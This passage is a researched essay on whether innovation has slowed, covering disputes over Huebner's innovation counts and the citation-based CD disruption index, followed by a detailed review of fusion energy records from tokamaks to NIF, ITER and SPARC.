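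Theodore Modis, a physicist and futurologist, also expected an S-curve. He told Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, that the rate of change was then at its peak, with as much change ahead as behind, which would put the world at 50% of the limit, not 85%. Modis revisited his predictions some twenty years later in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. An exponential trend would have brought three major milestones, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he had seen none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033. The test depends on Modis's own judgement of what counts as a milestone, a weakness critics also found in Huebner's list.

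### Who compiles the list, and when

Kurzweil told Adler that the list was arbitrary and so could not measure innovation. But according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, a 2012 study by Woodley found that Huebner's numbers had a correlation of 0.865 with figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, which Murray had gathered for a different purpose. This suggests that compilers agree fairly well about what was important, though they could still share a bias, since they draw on much the same histories.

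The list may be biased against improvements that nobody sees. John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, pointed out that a modern car's design, supply chain and manufacture involve a huge amount of computation, none of which chronicles record. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, presents Smart's argument that the automobile appears as one major innovation, even though a Toyota Prius has very different technology from a Model T. Huebner replied that if the people who chronicle technology don't notice something, it is probably minor, but this comes close to defining innovation as whatever chroniclers notice. He gave a better reply in his paper, where he observed that the list also counts some small steps separately, including 37 events involving space shuttle missions. He thought that deleting minor improvements would make the recent decline steeper.

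Another problem is a lack of hindsight. Bunch and Hellemans published in 2004 and covered events up to 2003, before anyone could know which inventions of the 1990s would matter. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) ended its count in 1999 for this reason, leaving Wikipedia's editors a quarter of a century to catch up. But a lack of hindsight can only explain a low count for the last few decades of a list, so it can hardly explain a decline that began in the 1870s.

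Buera and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt the 1873 peak, because their counts follow a different pattern over time. They used large language models to identify 54,079 technological innovations in English Wikipedia, more than six times as many as Bunch and Hellemans list. Innovations per person rose steadily for two centuries in the United States, stagnated in Britain after the first Industrial Revolution, and fell in Germany and France after the Second World War. Wikipedia has biases too, and its volunteers may well write more about the computers of the 1970s than about Victorian looms. The team's counts agreed well with patent applications, but that check only compared countries with one another between 1970 and 1999, so it does not show that the upward trend over two centuries is real.

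### Dividing by population

Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but his rate of innovations per person fell because population grew faster. Multiplying his fitted rate by population gives a yearly number of innovations that rose from about 23 in 1873, when the rate peaked, to about 41 around 1980, then fell to 34 in 2004.

Innovations per person measure how inventive the average person is, but the pace of change people experience depends more on the total, because they can use an invention wherever it was made. Buera and colleagues find that for the last three centuries one or two countries, with less than 10% of the world's population, have produced half of all innovations. When population grows quickly elsewhere, Huebner's per-person rate falls even if inventors are as productive as ever. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner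 Article*, interprets Huebner's result as reflecting a shrinking share of innovation-producing people in the world population.

Huebner defended dividing by population as a cautious choice. World output per person grew 9.62-fold in the twentieth century and population only 3.77-fold, so dividing by output per person would have produced a decline 2.55 times as large. Dividing by education spending would probably also have produced a larger decline. This is a fair point about how much innovation the world gets for its resources, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues measure as research productivity, but it doesn't show whether innovations are arriving more slowly.

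To avoid the problem of poor countries with fast-growing populations, Huebner also divided patents granted to US residents by the US population. That rate peaked in 1916, and he thought its history looked more like a bell curve than an exponential. But Bailey reports that the rate halved by 1985 and then recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999, and that Smart put it at 95% using newer data.

The recovery is not good evidence of more invention either, because patent laws changed a great deal over the period, as the Adam Smith Institute notes. Long before Huebner, Sanders (1962) reviewed patent statistics and other measures in *Some Difficulties in Measuring Inventive Activity* and judged none of them satisfactory, even as a crude measure of inventiveness.

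### The CD index

Raw counts give every invention equal weight. To avoid this, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations in a 2023 *Nature* paper, "Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time". It covered 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents and received worldwide press coverage. Its measure, the CD index, runs from −1 for work that consolidates what came before to 1 for work that disrupts it. The idea is that after disruptive work appears, people cite it and stop citing the work it built on.

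To score a paper, take everything published in the next five years that cites the paper, its references or both. Let *F* be the number of later works that cite only the paper, *B* the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite only its references. Then

CD = (*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*).

Suppose there are ten such works: four cite only the paper, three cite both, and three cite only the references. The paper scores (4 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.1. Now suppose the paper's reference list is missing from the database. The three works that cite both then seem to cite only the paper, and the three that cite only the references drop out of the calculation.

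| Later works that cite | Complete record | Reference list missing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the paper (*F*) | 4 | 7 |
| The paper and its references (*B*) | 3 | 0 |
| Only its references (*R*) | 3 | 0 |
| CD index | 0.1 | 1 |

When a record lists no references, *B* and *R* are always zero, so the formula becomes *F* ÷ *F* and a single citation gives the maximum score of 1. If older records are more often incomplete than newer ones, average disruptiveness will appear to fall even if the research has not changed.

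The 2023 study found that the average index fell steeply for papers between 1945 and 2010 and for patents between 1980 and 2010. Park, Leahey and Funk thought that researchers were relying on a narrower range of existing knowledge. They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant, so breakthroughs made up a smaller share of a much larger output. Huebner's figures also declined because the denominator grew.

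### Patents and the 1976 cut-off

Most of the measured decline in the disruptiveness of patents came from a data error. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2026) found in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, first released in 2024, that the 2023 study had dropped every citation to a patent issued before 1976. One patent from 1980 cites 13 earlier patents, all from 1958 to 1974, so it had no references in the study's data. A patent from 2003 kept all 11 of its references because none were to patents issued before 1976.

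Macher and colleagues restored the older citations that the cut-off had excluded. This lowered the average index for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09 but left the average for 2010 at 0.05. The decline between those years shrank from 0.34 to 0.04, so the cut-off accounted for 88% of the original decline. They also moved the cut-off to 1986 and then to 1996. Each time, the index started high just after the new date and then dropped steeply, so the method produces a decline wherever the cut-off is set.

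A second error worked in the opposite direction. Since late 2000 the US patent office has published applications before granting them, and inventors now often cite the application instead of the granted patent. Leaving those citations out makes recent patents look more disruptive than they are. With both errors corrected, the average index fell slightly until 2005 and has been roughly stable since.

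On the corrected figures, the number of very highly disruptive patents more than doubled between 1980 and 2016. Total patenting also grew, so the number could have doubled without any rise in their share. In the data that Macher and colleagues use, the patent office granted an average of about 118,000 patents a year in 1980–2010 and 277,000 a year in 2011–2016.

### Papers with missing references

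The dispute about scientific papers is harder to settle. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that the 2023 study's histograms omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 because of a bug in plotting software, though the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these works, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

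Most of these top scorers seemed to have no references. Holst and colleagues could not check this for the papers in Web of Science, the subscription database used in the 2023 study, so they used SciSciNet, an open alternative. In SciSciNet, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. The team checked the original documents for a random sample of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did cite earlier work. Records without references also became less common over time, and Holst and colleagues concluded that the falling curve reflects improvements in record-keeping.

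Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answered that much of the problem came from SciSciNet, where the share of works without references is nearly three times as high as in their own data. They found 48 of the critics' sampled papers in Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references of 45. The 2023 study had excluded the other three. This answers the criticism based on the sample well, but it does not explain why removing the top scorers from Web of Science also flattened the curve. Park and colleagues object that removing every work with a score of 1 also discards real breakthroughs. Several founding patents of biotechnology, including one on monoclonal antibodies, cite no earlier patents.

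Park and colleagues also ran the critics' statistical model, which has a separate term for works without references. The predicted index for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. With tens of millions of papers, almost any change would be statistically significant, so the size of the fall matters more. It is 4% of the index's range, which runs from −1 to 1. Yet Park and colleagues calculate that an increase of that size would lift a middle-ranking paper to the 93rd percentile, and that it is nearly the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). Both comparisons are correct, because most papers' scores are close together.

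For patents, the same model gave a fall of 0.155. This result is harder to accept because Park and colleagues used their original patent data, which left out citations from before 1976. The extra term corrects for patents whose references were all removed by the cut-off, but not for patents that lost only some.

### The same simulation, read two ways

Both sides also tested the index on shuffled data, in which citations are rearranged at random but each paper keeps the same number of references and citations. Holst and colleagues found that the average index fell in the shuffled networks almost exactly as it did in the real one. They took this as proof that the decline was an artefact, since random citations contain no scientific revolutions. A paper with no references still has none after the shuffle, so it scores 1 both times.

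Park and colleagues replied that shuffling also leaves *R* almost unchanged, so the two curves would look alike anyway. When they took *R* out of the formula, the real index still fell and the shuffled one stayed flat. But they explain that the shuffled index stays close to 1, its maximum, because papers in a shuffled network almost never cite both a paper and its references. It would be flat whatever had caused the real decline, so its flatness is weak evidence. In a more convincing test, they compared each paper's score with its own score in the shuffled networks, and a significant decline remained for both papers and patents.

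Longer reference lists could also produce a decline. If 33 later works, instead of three, cited only the paper's references in the example above, the score would fall from 0.1 to 1 ÷ 40, or 0.025, although the paper had displaced just as much earlier work. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) make this kind of growth their main objection in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. According to The Economist, they argue that the average score should be expected to fall simply because there is more work to cite, and their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

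### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

*Nature* published the critique and a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) together on 12 August 2026, almost three years after the critics submitted their paper. The title of the critique's preprint called dataset artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but the published title says more cautiously that they "can partially drive" it.

The two camps' universities announced opposite results. Vrije Universiteit Brussel said that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected, though Vincent Ginis, who led the critique, added that this does not show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, reported that a large decline remains in the critics' own dataset, even with their exclusions and model. It added that one in five works in the critics' sample was not research but an editorial, an obituary, a book review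 or even a children's book. The Economist found that the two sides still disagreed about Web of Science. Holst said that his team had reconstructed the original use of the database and that the critique held, while Funk said they had done it improperly.

INSEAD also cites more than 100 independent studies that found declining disruptiveness. Studies that use the same databases may share the same faults, so those that don't rely on citations are the most useful. At least for patents, their results conflict. Macher and colleagues cite one that measures novelty by new two-word phrases and has different findings from theirs, and another that found a sharp rise in novel patent applications since 2005.

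Little evidence therefore remains for a steep fall in disruptive patents. A smaller decline probably remains for papers, but nobody has yet shown how much of it comes from changing citation habits.

### What citations can show about technology

Even with a perfect database, it would still be unclear what the index measures. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, re-examined data from a study that had used the index to compare countries. Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers, compared with 26.9% for China. The top ten countries averaged about 2,600 authors each, and the bottom ten about 40,000. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems may simply cite differently, for example by replacing international references with local ones. They also point out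 that a paper can score well without being influential. A paper cited by three later papers can score 0.33 if only one of them also cites its references.

Nobel-winning papers score higher on the index on average than ordinary papers, so group averages can be informative even when individual scores are not. But comparing groups within one period is easier than comparing papers from 1950 with papers from 2010, because reference lists, databases and publishing habits changed in between.

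A further difficulty for technology is that consolidating work can matter as much as disruptive work. Lorenz-Meyer (2024), in *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*, uses the example of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions to a cell's protein-making machinery. Its discovery in the 1960s was disruptive. The Covid-19 vaccines built on that discovery, so they count as consolidating, but they helped to end a pandemic. Similarly, a patent on a new generation of chips would naturally cite the previous one, so the chip industry could score low on disruption every year while still keeping up with Moore's law.

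Citations can show whether researchers still refer to older work, but not how fast a machine runs, what it costs or whether anyone uses it. When Adler asked Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, about Huebner's list in 2005, Drexler recommended measuring capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport, the bandwidth of data channels and the cost of computation. He noted that some had followed exponential trends and some had not.

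## The performance record of fusion experiments

Fusion suits the direct approach that Drexler recommended, because researchers have published the same few measurements for one machine after another since the 1950s. The figures improved rapidly until the mid-1990s. In 1997 one machine released fusion energy equal to 63% of the energy used to heat its fuel, and no experiment exceeded that percentage until a laser facility did in 2021.

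### What fusion fuel has to do

Most fusion projects plan to burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse, they form a helium nucleus and a neutron and release 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The neutron carries 14.1 MeV of this. It has no electric charge, so it escapes the fuel, and a power station would collect its energy as heat in the surrounding walls. The helium nucleus carries the other 3.5 MeV and, because it is charged, tends to stay in the fuel and keep it hot.

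Nuclei repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless they move very fast, which takes temperatures well above those at the centre of the Sun. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons. Physicists express plasma temperatures in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius.

In 1955 the British researcher John Lawson worked out how hot, dense and long-lasting the plasma in a power-producing fusion reactor must be. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) retrace his argument in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. Lawson began by comparing the heat supplied by the helium nuclei that fusion produces with the energy that a hot plasma radiates away. Both grow with the square of the density, so which is larger depends only on temperature. Below 4.3 keV, or about 50 million degrees, a deuterium-tritium plasma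 always radiates more energy than the helium nuclei supply, so it cannot keep itself hot.

A plasma also leaks heat to its surroundings. The energy confinement time measures how slowly it does so, and equals the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate of loss. In 2022, for example, ST40, a machine belonging to the British company Tokamak Energy, stored about 24.5 kilojoules of heat while absorbing 2 megawatts (MW) of heating, so its confinement time was about 0.012 seconds.

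To stay at a steady temperature, a plasma has to gain heat as fast as it loses it:

heat from helium nuclei + heating from outside = radiation + leakage.

Writing out each term and rearranging gives

*n* × *T* × τ = 3*T*² ÷ [(*f* + 1/*Q*) × *R* × *E* ÷ 4 − *C* × √*T*].

On the left, *n* is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, *T* is the temperature and τ is the energy confinement time; their product is called the "triple product". On the right, *E* is the energy from one reaction, *f* is the share of it that helium carries (about 0.2), *R* describes how readily nuclei fuse at temperature *T*, and *C* is a constant for radiation. *Q* is fusion power divided by the outside heating that the plasma absorbs. It is slightly higher than scientific gain, which is fusion power divided by all the heating delivered to the fuel, including the part the plasma doesn't absorb. If the plasma needs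 no outside heating, *Q* is infinite, and physicists call this ignition.

The right-hand side depends only on temperature and gain. A given gain therefore requires a certain temperature and, at that temperature, a certain value of density times confinement time. These two requirements are the Lawson criteria. A higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, so a laser experiment lasting a ten-billionth of a second can have the same goal as a magnetic one lasting several seconds.

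### Where the triple product misleads

The triple product sums up an experiment in one number. A magnetic machine at the best temperature, about 20 to 27 keV, needs a triple product of roughly 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre to reach a gain of 1. ST40 reached 6.3 × 10¹⁸, less than a hundredth of that.

But Wurzel and Hsu (2025) warn in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that temperature is not interchangeable with density or confinement time. In 2018 the MagLIF experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico reached a triple product of 1.1 × 10²¹. Its fuel was at only 2.6 keV, below Lawson's minimum of 4.3 keV, so the experiment was nowhere near a gain of 1.

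The triple product is also a poor guide when a plasma is too hot. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton achieved the highest triple product of any tokamak (a ring-shaped magnetic machine). Wurzel and Hsu date the record to 1996 in their text but to 17 February 1995 in their list of individual shots. The plasma was at 43 keV, far above the ideal temperature, and the gain was only 0.16. In 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), in England, reached a gain of 0.63 with a triple product about 40% lower. Gain is therefore the better measure for machines that produce substantial fusion energy.

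### The tokamak record

The table shows the tokamak record from the Soviet T-3 onwards, using Wurzel and Hsu's data. Both products are in units of 10¹⁸. The last two rows give projected peak values for machines still under construction.

| Year | Tokamak | Temperature, keV | Density × confinement time | Triple product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1974 | TFR | 0.95 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
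| 1978 | Alcator A | 0.8 | 30 | 24 |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.5 | 78 | 120 |
| 1991 | JET | 18.6 | 33 | 610 |
| 1995 | TFTR | 43 | 18 | 790 |
| 2021 | JET | 11 | 20 | 220 |
| 2027 | SPARC (projected) | 20 | 310 | 6,200 |
| 2039 | ITER (projected) | 20 | 370 | 7,400 |

Between 1969 and 1995 the record triple product rose about 40,000-fold. It doubled every 20 months on average, faster than the number of transistors on a chip. But progress slowed long before it stopped. The record doubled about every 14 months until 1984, then about every four years until 1995.

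The source of the improvement also changed. Until 1984 most of it came from better density and confinement. After that it came entirely from temperature, which rose from 1.5 to 43 keV while density times confinement time fell by three quarters. Raising the temperature was worthwhile because Alcator C was far too cold for useful fusion. It could not produce another large advance after 1995 because TFTR was already hotter than the ideal. Any such advance had to come from density and confinement, which would have to improve almost twentyfold.

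Gain rose quickly in the 1990s. JET reached 0.12 in 1991, TFTR reached 0.28 in 1994, and JET reached 0.63 in October 1997, when it produced about 16 MW of fusion power from 26 MW of heating. No tokamak has exceeded that gain since.

JET did set records for fusion energy before it closed, releasing 59 megajoules (MJ) in one pulse in December 2021 and 69 MJ in another in October 2023. The 1997 pulse with the best gain had released only 14 MJ. The two later pulses released more energy because they lasted longer, but gain compares output with input, and their gains were only 0.33 and 0.37. In the 59 MJ pulse, JET averaged about 10 MW of fusion power over five seconds, from 31 MW of heating. Wurzel and Hsu explain that the team wanted long pulses and a rehearsal of the conditions planned for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, and was not trying to raise the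 gain.

### Why the tokamak records stopped

No series of larger tokamaks has failed to beat JET. One would expect such a series if tokamaks had reached a physical limit. The newer tokamaks in Wurzel and Hsu's list, such as EAST in China and KSTAR in South Korea, have triple products below 10¹⁹, but their builders wanted to study other problems, such as holding a plasma for a long time. TFTR and JET are the only tokamaks in the list that produced appreciable gain.

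Machine size explains more. Under Post's rule, confinement time grows with the square of a machine's dimensions, so building a much bigger machine is an obvious way to get a twentyfold improvement. ITER's designers expect a confinement time of 3.7 seconds, seven times JET's in 1997, at about three times the density. According to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*, the plasma will fill 840 cubic metres, six times the volume in the largest tokamak now running.

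A machine as large as ITER is expensive. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) puts its cost at €22 billion, and 35 nations are sharing the work. Once governments had agreed to build it together, progress in tokamak gain depended on this one project. Construction began in 2010 with first plasma due in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). In 2016 ITER's council moved that date to 2025, and a 2024 plan postponed operation again, to the mid-2030s.

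Much of the recent delay came from manufacturing. In July 2023 engineers had to lift a module back out of the machine because the edges they needed to weld were the wrong shape and the cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked (Chip, *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata*, 2026). Disassembling it took about half a year, and repairs to the edges of the vessel's sectors lasted until 2026.

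The effects of funding and machine size are hard to separate. More money might have paid for a large tokamak in the 1990s, as Post's warning about declining budgets implied, but the next machine had to be so large because of the physics of confinement. Returns were diminishing, but that doesn't show that improvement had become impossible. However, nobody has yet made a plasma like the one ITER's designers expect, so unwelcome physical effects could still appear at that scale.

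Other magnetic designs kept improving while progress in tokamaks paused. Stellarators shape their magnetic field with twisted magnets instead of a current in the plasma. Their triple product rose from 8.6 × 10¹⁷ in 1980 to 1.5 × 10¹⁹ in 2002 and 6.2 × 10¹⁹ in 2017, which is about the level of tokamaks in the early 1980s.

### The laser route

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, confines its fuel using lasers instead of magnets. It fires 192 beams at a small target, producing a burst of x-rays around a capsule of deuterium and tritium. The outside of the capsule explodes, driving the rest inwards and squeezing the fuel until its centre begins to fuse. The fusion has to happen before the fuel flies apart.

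Wurzel and Hsu's list includes both the facility's best shots and some weaker ones.

| Date | Fusion energy, MJ | Laser energy, MJ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 0.017 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| August 2017 | 0.053 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 0.17 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.69 |
| September 2022 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.59 |
| December 2022 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| October 2023 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
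| February 2024 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| November 2024 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| April 2025 | 8.6 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

Gain rose almost eightfold between February and August 2021 because, in the August shot, helium nuclei heated the centre of the fuel faster than it lost energy. The centre grew hotter and fused faster, and the burn began to spread into the colder fuel around it. The temperature nearly doubled, from 5.7 to 10.9 keV. This was ignition in the physical sense, but the fuel still released less energy than the laser had delivered. The December 2022 shot was the first controlled fusion experiment to exceed a gain of 1.

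Near such a threshold, small improvements and small flaws have large effects. In February 2025 a new target design yielded 5 MJ. In April the same design yielded 8.6 MJ from almost the same laser energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the difference to a better-made target and improved laser delivery.

The new design changed the capsule's carbon shell, which contains a little tungsten to stop x-rays from heating the fuel too early. In the old design, the tungsten formed a thin layer with sharp edges, which simulations showed could set off instabilities that mix shell material into the fuel and spoil the burn. In the new capsules, the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually. According to *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), two experiments with the new design produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable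 shot with the old design.

NIF has since cut its maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ, which is less than the record shot used. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) attributes the cut to debris damaging the final optics and to late funding for refurbishment. In February 2026 Brunton, the facility's director, planned to restore 2.05 MJ towards the end of that fiscal year by refurbishing the 32 worst beamlines, and to consider returning to 2.2 MJ the year after. An upgrade to 2.6 MJ could begin operating in 2032 if funding arrives, and the laboratory expects it to yield more than 30 MJ, a gain of about 12.

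### One shot, two kinds of gain

The April 2025 shot looks very different depending on which energy input one counts. Measured against the laser light that reached the target, the gain was

8.6 MJ ÷ 2.08 MJ = 4.13.

Producing that light took far more electricity. After the 2022 shot, Livermore's scientists put the electricity drawn from the grid at roughly 300 MJ. If the 2025 shot needed about the same, the gain was

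8.6 MJ ÷ 300 MJ ≈ 0.03.

The fusion energy was therefore about 3% of the electricity used. That energy was heat, and a power station turns only around 40% of its heat into electricity, so the shot could have returned about 1% of the electricity it drew.

The laser accounts for most of the difference, since less than 1% of the electricity ended up as light on the target. NIF's designers built it to study fusion and nuclear weapons, which did not require an efficient laser. A power station would need an efficient laser and much higher gain. Wurzel and Hsu suggest a gain of at least 100 for lasers and at least 20 for magnetic machines.

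An example shows why the two figures differ. Suppose a power station's lasers turn 10% of their electricity into light. With a gain of 100, each unit of electricity becomes 0.1 units of light, then 10 units of fusion heat, then 4 units of electricity. One of those has to go back to the lasers, leaving three to sell. With a gain of 25, nothing is left to sell. A magnetic machine whose heating system is 50% efficient needs a gain of only 20 to have three units left, though this leaves out the power for its cooling systems and magnets.

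ITER illustrates those extra demands. Its builders aim for 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a gain of 10. But World Nuclear News reports that it may need another 300 MW of electricity to run. Even if the heating systems wasted nothing, the total input would be 350 MW. ITER has no turbines, but if it could turn its 500 MW of heat into electricity at 40% efficiency, it would generate 200 MW, less than it consumed.

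### How stronger magnets shrink the machine

Until recently, the only obvious way to improve on JET was to build something very large. Stronger magnets offer an alternative. The pressure that a magnetic field exerts grows with the square of its strength, and a tokamak can hold a plasma only up to a certain fraction of that pressure. Doubling the field therefore allows four times the plasma pressure, which at a fixed temperature means four times the density. Because a fusion reaction requires two nuclei to meet, fusion power per cubic metre grows with the square of the density, so it increases sixteenfold when the field doubles.

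Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company that grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is using this principle in a tokamak called SPARC. According to Shankland, its magnets will produce up to 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 tesla in ITER's plasma. Both teams expect a temperature of about 20 keV. SPARC should have four times ITER's density, so it can nearly match ITER's product of density and confinement time while holding its heat for 0.77 seconds, compared with 3.7 for ITER. By Post's rule, a machine that needs a fifth of the confinement time can be a little under half as wide, with about a tenth of the volume. In practice SPARC can be smaller still, because a stronger field also slows the leakage of heat.

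Small tokamaks with strong magnetic fields are an old idea. Alcator C used this design to set its record in 1984, and *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) presents a successor that ran at MIT until 2016 as SPARC's forerunner. SPARC's magnet material is new. Ordinary superconductors stop working in very strong fields, and copper magnets consume enormous power and overheat. SPARC's magnets use "high-temperature" superconductors, which still need cooling to −253 °C but tolerate much stronger fields.

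Shankland reports that when plasma physicists reviewed early plans for SPARC, their main doubt was whether anyone could build the magnets. CFS successfully tested a large prototype in 2021, and by August 2026 it had tested 13 of the production magnets, with nearly identical results. This is the company's own account, but a working magnet is easy to verify. It is still uncertain whether the plasma will behave as predicted. SPARC's projected density times confinement time is about 18 times that of JET's best-gain result. CFS has designed for a gain above 10, so the plasma could perform much worse than planned and still exceed a gain of 1.

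### The machines under construction in late 2026

On 25 and 26 November 2026, engineers lowered the seventh of ITER's nine main modules into place. The load weighed almost 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear and had 48 millimetres of clearance on each side at the tightest point. The last of the steel vessel's nine sectors had already reached the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Chip reports that assembly is about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule and that the last two modules should be in place by the second quarter of 2027.

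Crews must then weld the sectors into one airtight chamber and install the equipment inside it. ITER should start research in 2034 and reach full magnetic power in 2036. It will not burn deuterium and tritium until 2039, so even if it keeps to this schedule, it will not attempt a gain record until 42 years after JET set its own.

SPARC could get there sooner. It needs 18 main magnets of 24 tonnes each. According to Génération-NT's *CFS : la fusion nucléaire passe à la vitesse supérieure*, CFS installed the first in January 2026, planned to install the rest by the end of the summer and aimed for net energy gain in 2027. Progress may have been slower. Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reported at the end of July that SPARC was about 80% complete and that the chief executive would not give a completion date. In late August the company expected operation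 to begin "in coming months". The team will start with low-power plasmas and work up, so a start in 2027 would not bring gain above 1 straight away.

Other companies have chosen designs with much weaker results so far because they hope these will be cheaper to build and run. General Fusion, in Canada, squeezes a magnetised plasma inside a metal wall that collapses within milliseconds. The difficulty is compressing the plasma before its heat escapes. In an earlier series of experiments, the electrons lost their heat in about 50 microseconds while compression took 139, so they did not get hotter. In results co-authored with the UK Atomic Energy Authority, General Fusion (2026) reported in October that its new machine had heated electrons to 1.1 keV. This shows that the method can work, though T-3 reached about the same electron temperature in 1969. The company's next target is 10 keV.

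Helion, in Washington State, fires rings of plasma at each other and compresses them with magnets. It hopes to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma, which would avoid the losses of a steam turbine and lower the gain it needs. The company has agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. Wurzel and Hsu's compilation of peer-reviewed results includes none from Helion's recent machines, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the company.

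Private money now pays for much of this work. The July funding round brought the total invested in CFS to $4 billion, which the company said was about 30% of all capital raised by fusion firms worldwide. That implies a total of around $13 billion, a little over half the cost of ITER. Power Magazine estimates that China has put between $6.5 billion and $13 billion of public and government-directed money into fusion. Several projects are now under way, so one delay no longer holds up the whole field as ITER's delays did.

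### From gain to a power station

High gain would still leave several problems, and tritium supply is one of the hardest. Tritium decays with a half-life of about twelve years, so almost none exists in nature. A power station producing 1,000 MW of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms a year, more than the world's civilian stock. It would have to make its own, which no fusion machine has yet done, by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Some neutrons escape or hit something else, so the surroundings must also contain a material that releases extra neutrons when struck.

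The same neutrons damage the machine. They carry four fifths of the fusion energy, and magnets cannot steer them away from the walls, where they knock atoms out of place and make metals brittle and radioactive. Existing experiments produce too few neutrons to show how a wall would hold up over years of use. JET's record pulse, for example, released 69 MJ of fusion energy, which a 1,000 MW power station would release in 0.07 seconds.

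A laser fusion power station would also need to fire 5 to 20 shots a second, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target*. NIF achieved ignition ten times between December 2022 and October 2025. At ten shots a second, a power station would use 864,000 targets a day. Each would have to be made precisely enough to avoid the flaws that can halve NIF's yield, and cheaply enough for electricity sales to cover its cost. Inertia Enterprises (2026), which has $450 million in funding, is working with Livermore on faster ways to make targets and on better laser components.

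The cost of the whole plant also matters, including repairs inside a radioactive chamber. Wurzel and Hsu treat engineering and its economics, as well as social acceptance, as equal in importance to energy gain. They note that the designs with the best physics results may not become the first widely used power stations. Records of gain do not measure these other factors, and a plant with excellent gain could still be too unreliable to be useful to an electricity company.

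### What stalled and what resumed

| Measure | Earlier record | Record in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokamak triple product, units of 10¹⁸ | 790 (TFTR, 1995) | unchanged |
| Tokamak gain | 0.63 (JET, 1997) | unchanged |
| Fusion energy from one tokamak pulse | 22 MJ (JET, 1997) | 69 MJ (JET, 2023) |
| Stellarator triple product, units of 10¹⁸ | 15 (W7-AS, 2002) | 62 (W7-X, 2017) |
| Laser gain | 0.03 (NIF, 2017) | 4.13 (NIF, 2025) |

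Tokamaks, the design on which most early hopes for fusion rested, advanced quickly and then stalled. For fusion as a whole, JET's 1997 gain record stood for nearly 24 years, until NIF reached 0.69 in August 2021. The record has since risen sixfold in less than four years.

That rise overstates progress towards a power station, because laser fusion needs a higher gain than magnetic fusion. JET's 0.63 was about 3% of the 20 that Wurzel and Hsu suggest for magnetic fusion, and NIF's 4.13 is about 4% of the 100 they suggest for lasers. By this rough measure, laser fusion is now slightly ahead of where tokamaks were in 1997.

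SPARC should help to show why tokamaks stalled. If it passes a gain of 1 with roughly the plasma its designers expect, tokamaks stalled for thirty years mainly because no affordable machine could beat JET. If its magnets reach full strength and the plasma still loses heat much faster than predicted, the case for a physical obstacle will be much stronger.

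## The cost and reach of spaceflight

Engineers have known the main physical limit on rockets for more than a century, whereas nobody yet knows how well a tokamak the size of ITER will hold its heat. Chemical rockets came close to their limit in the 1960s, but launch prices still had room to fall. They barely fell for decades after Apollo, then dropped sharply after 2010.

### The rocket equation

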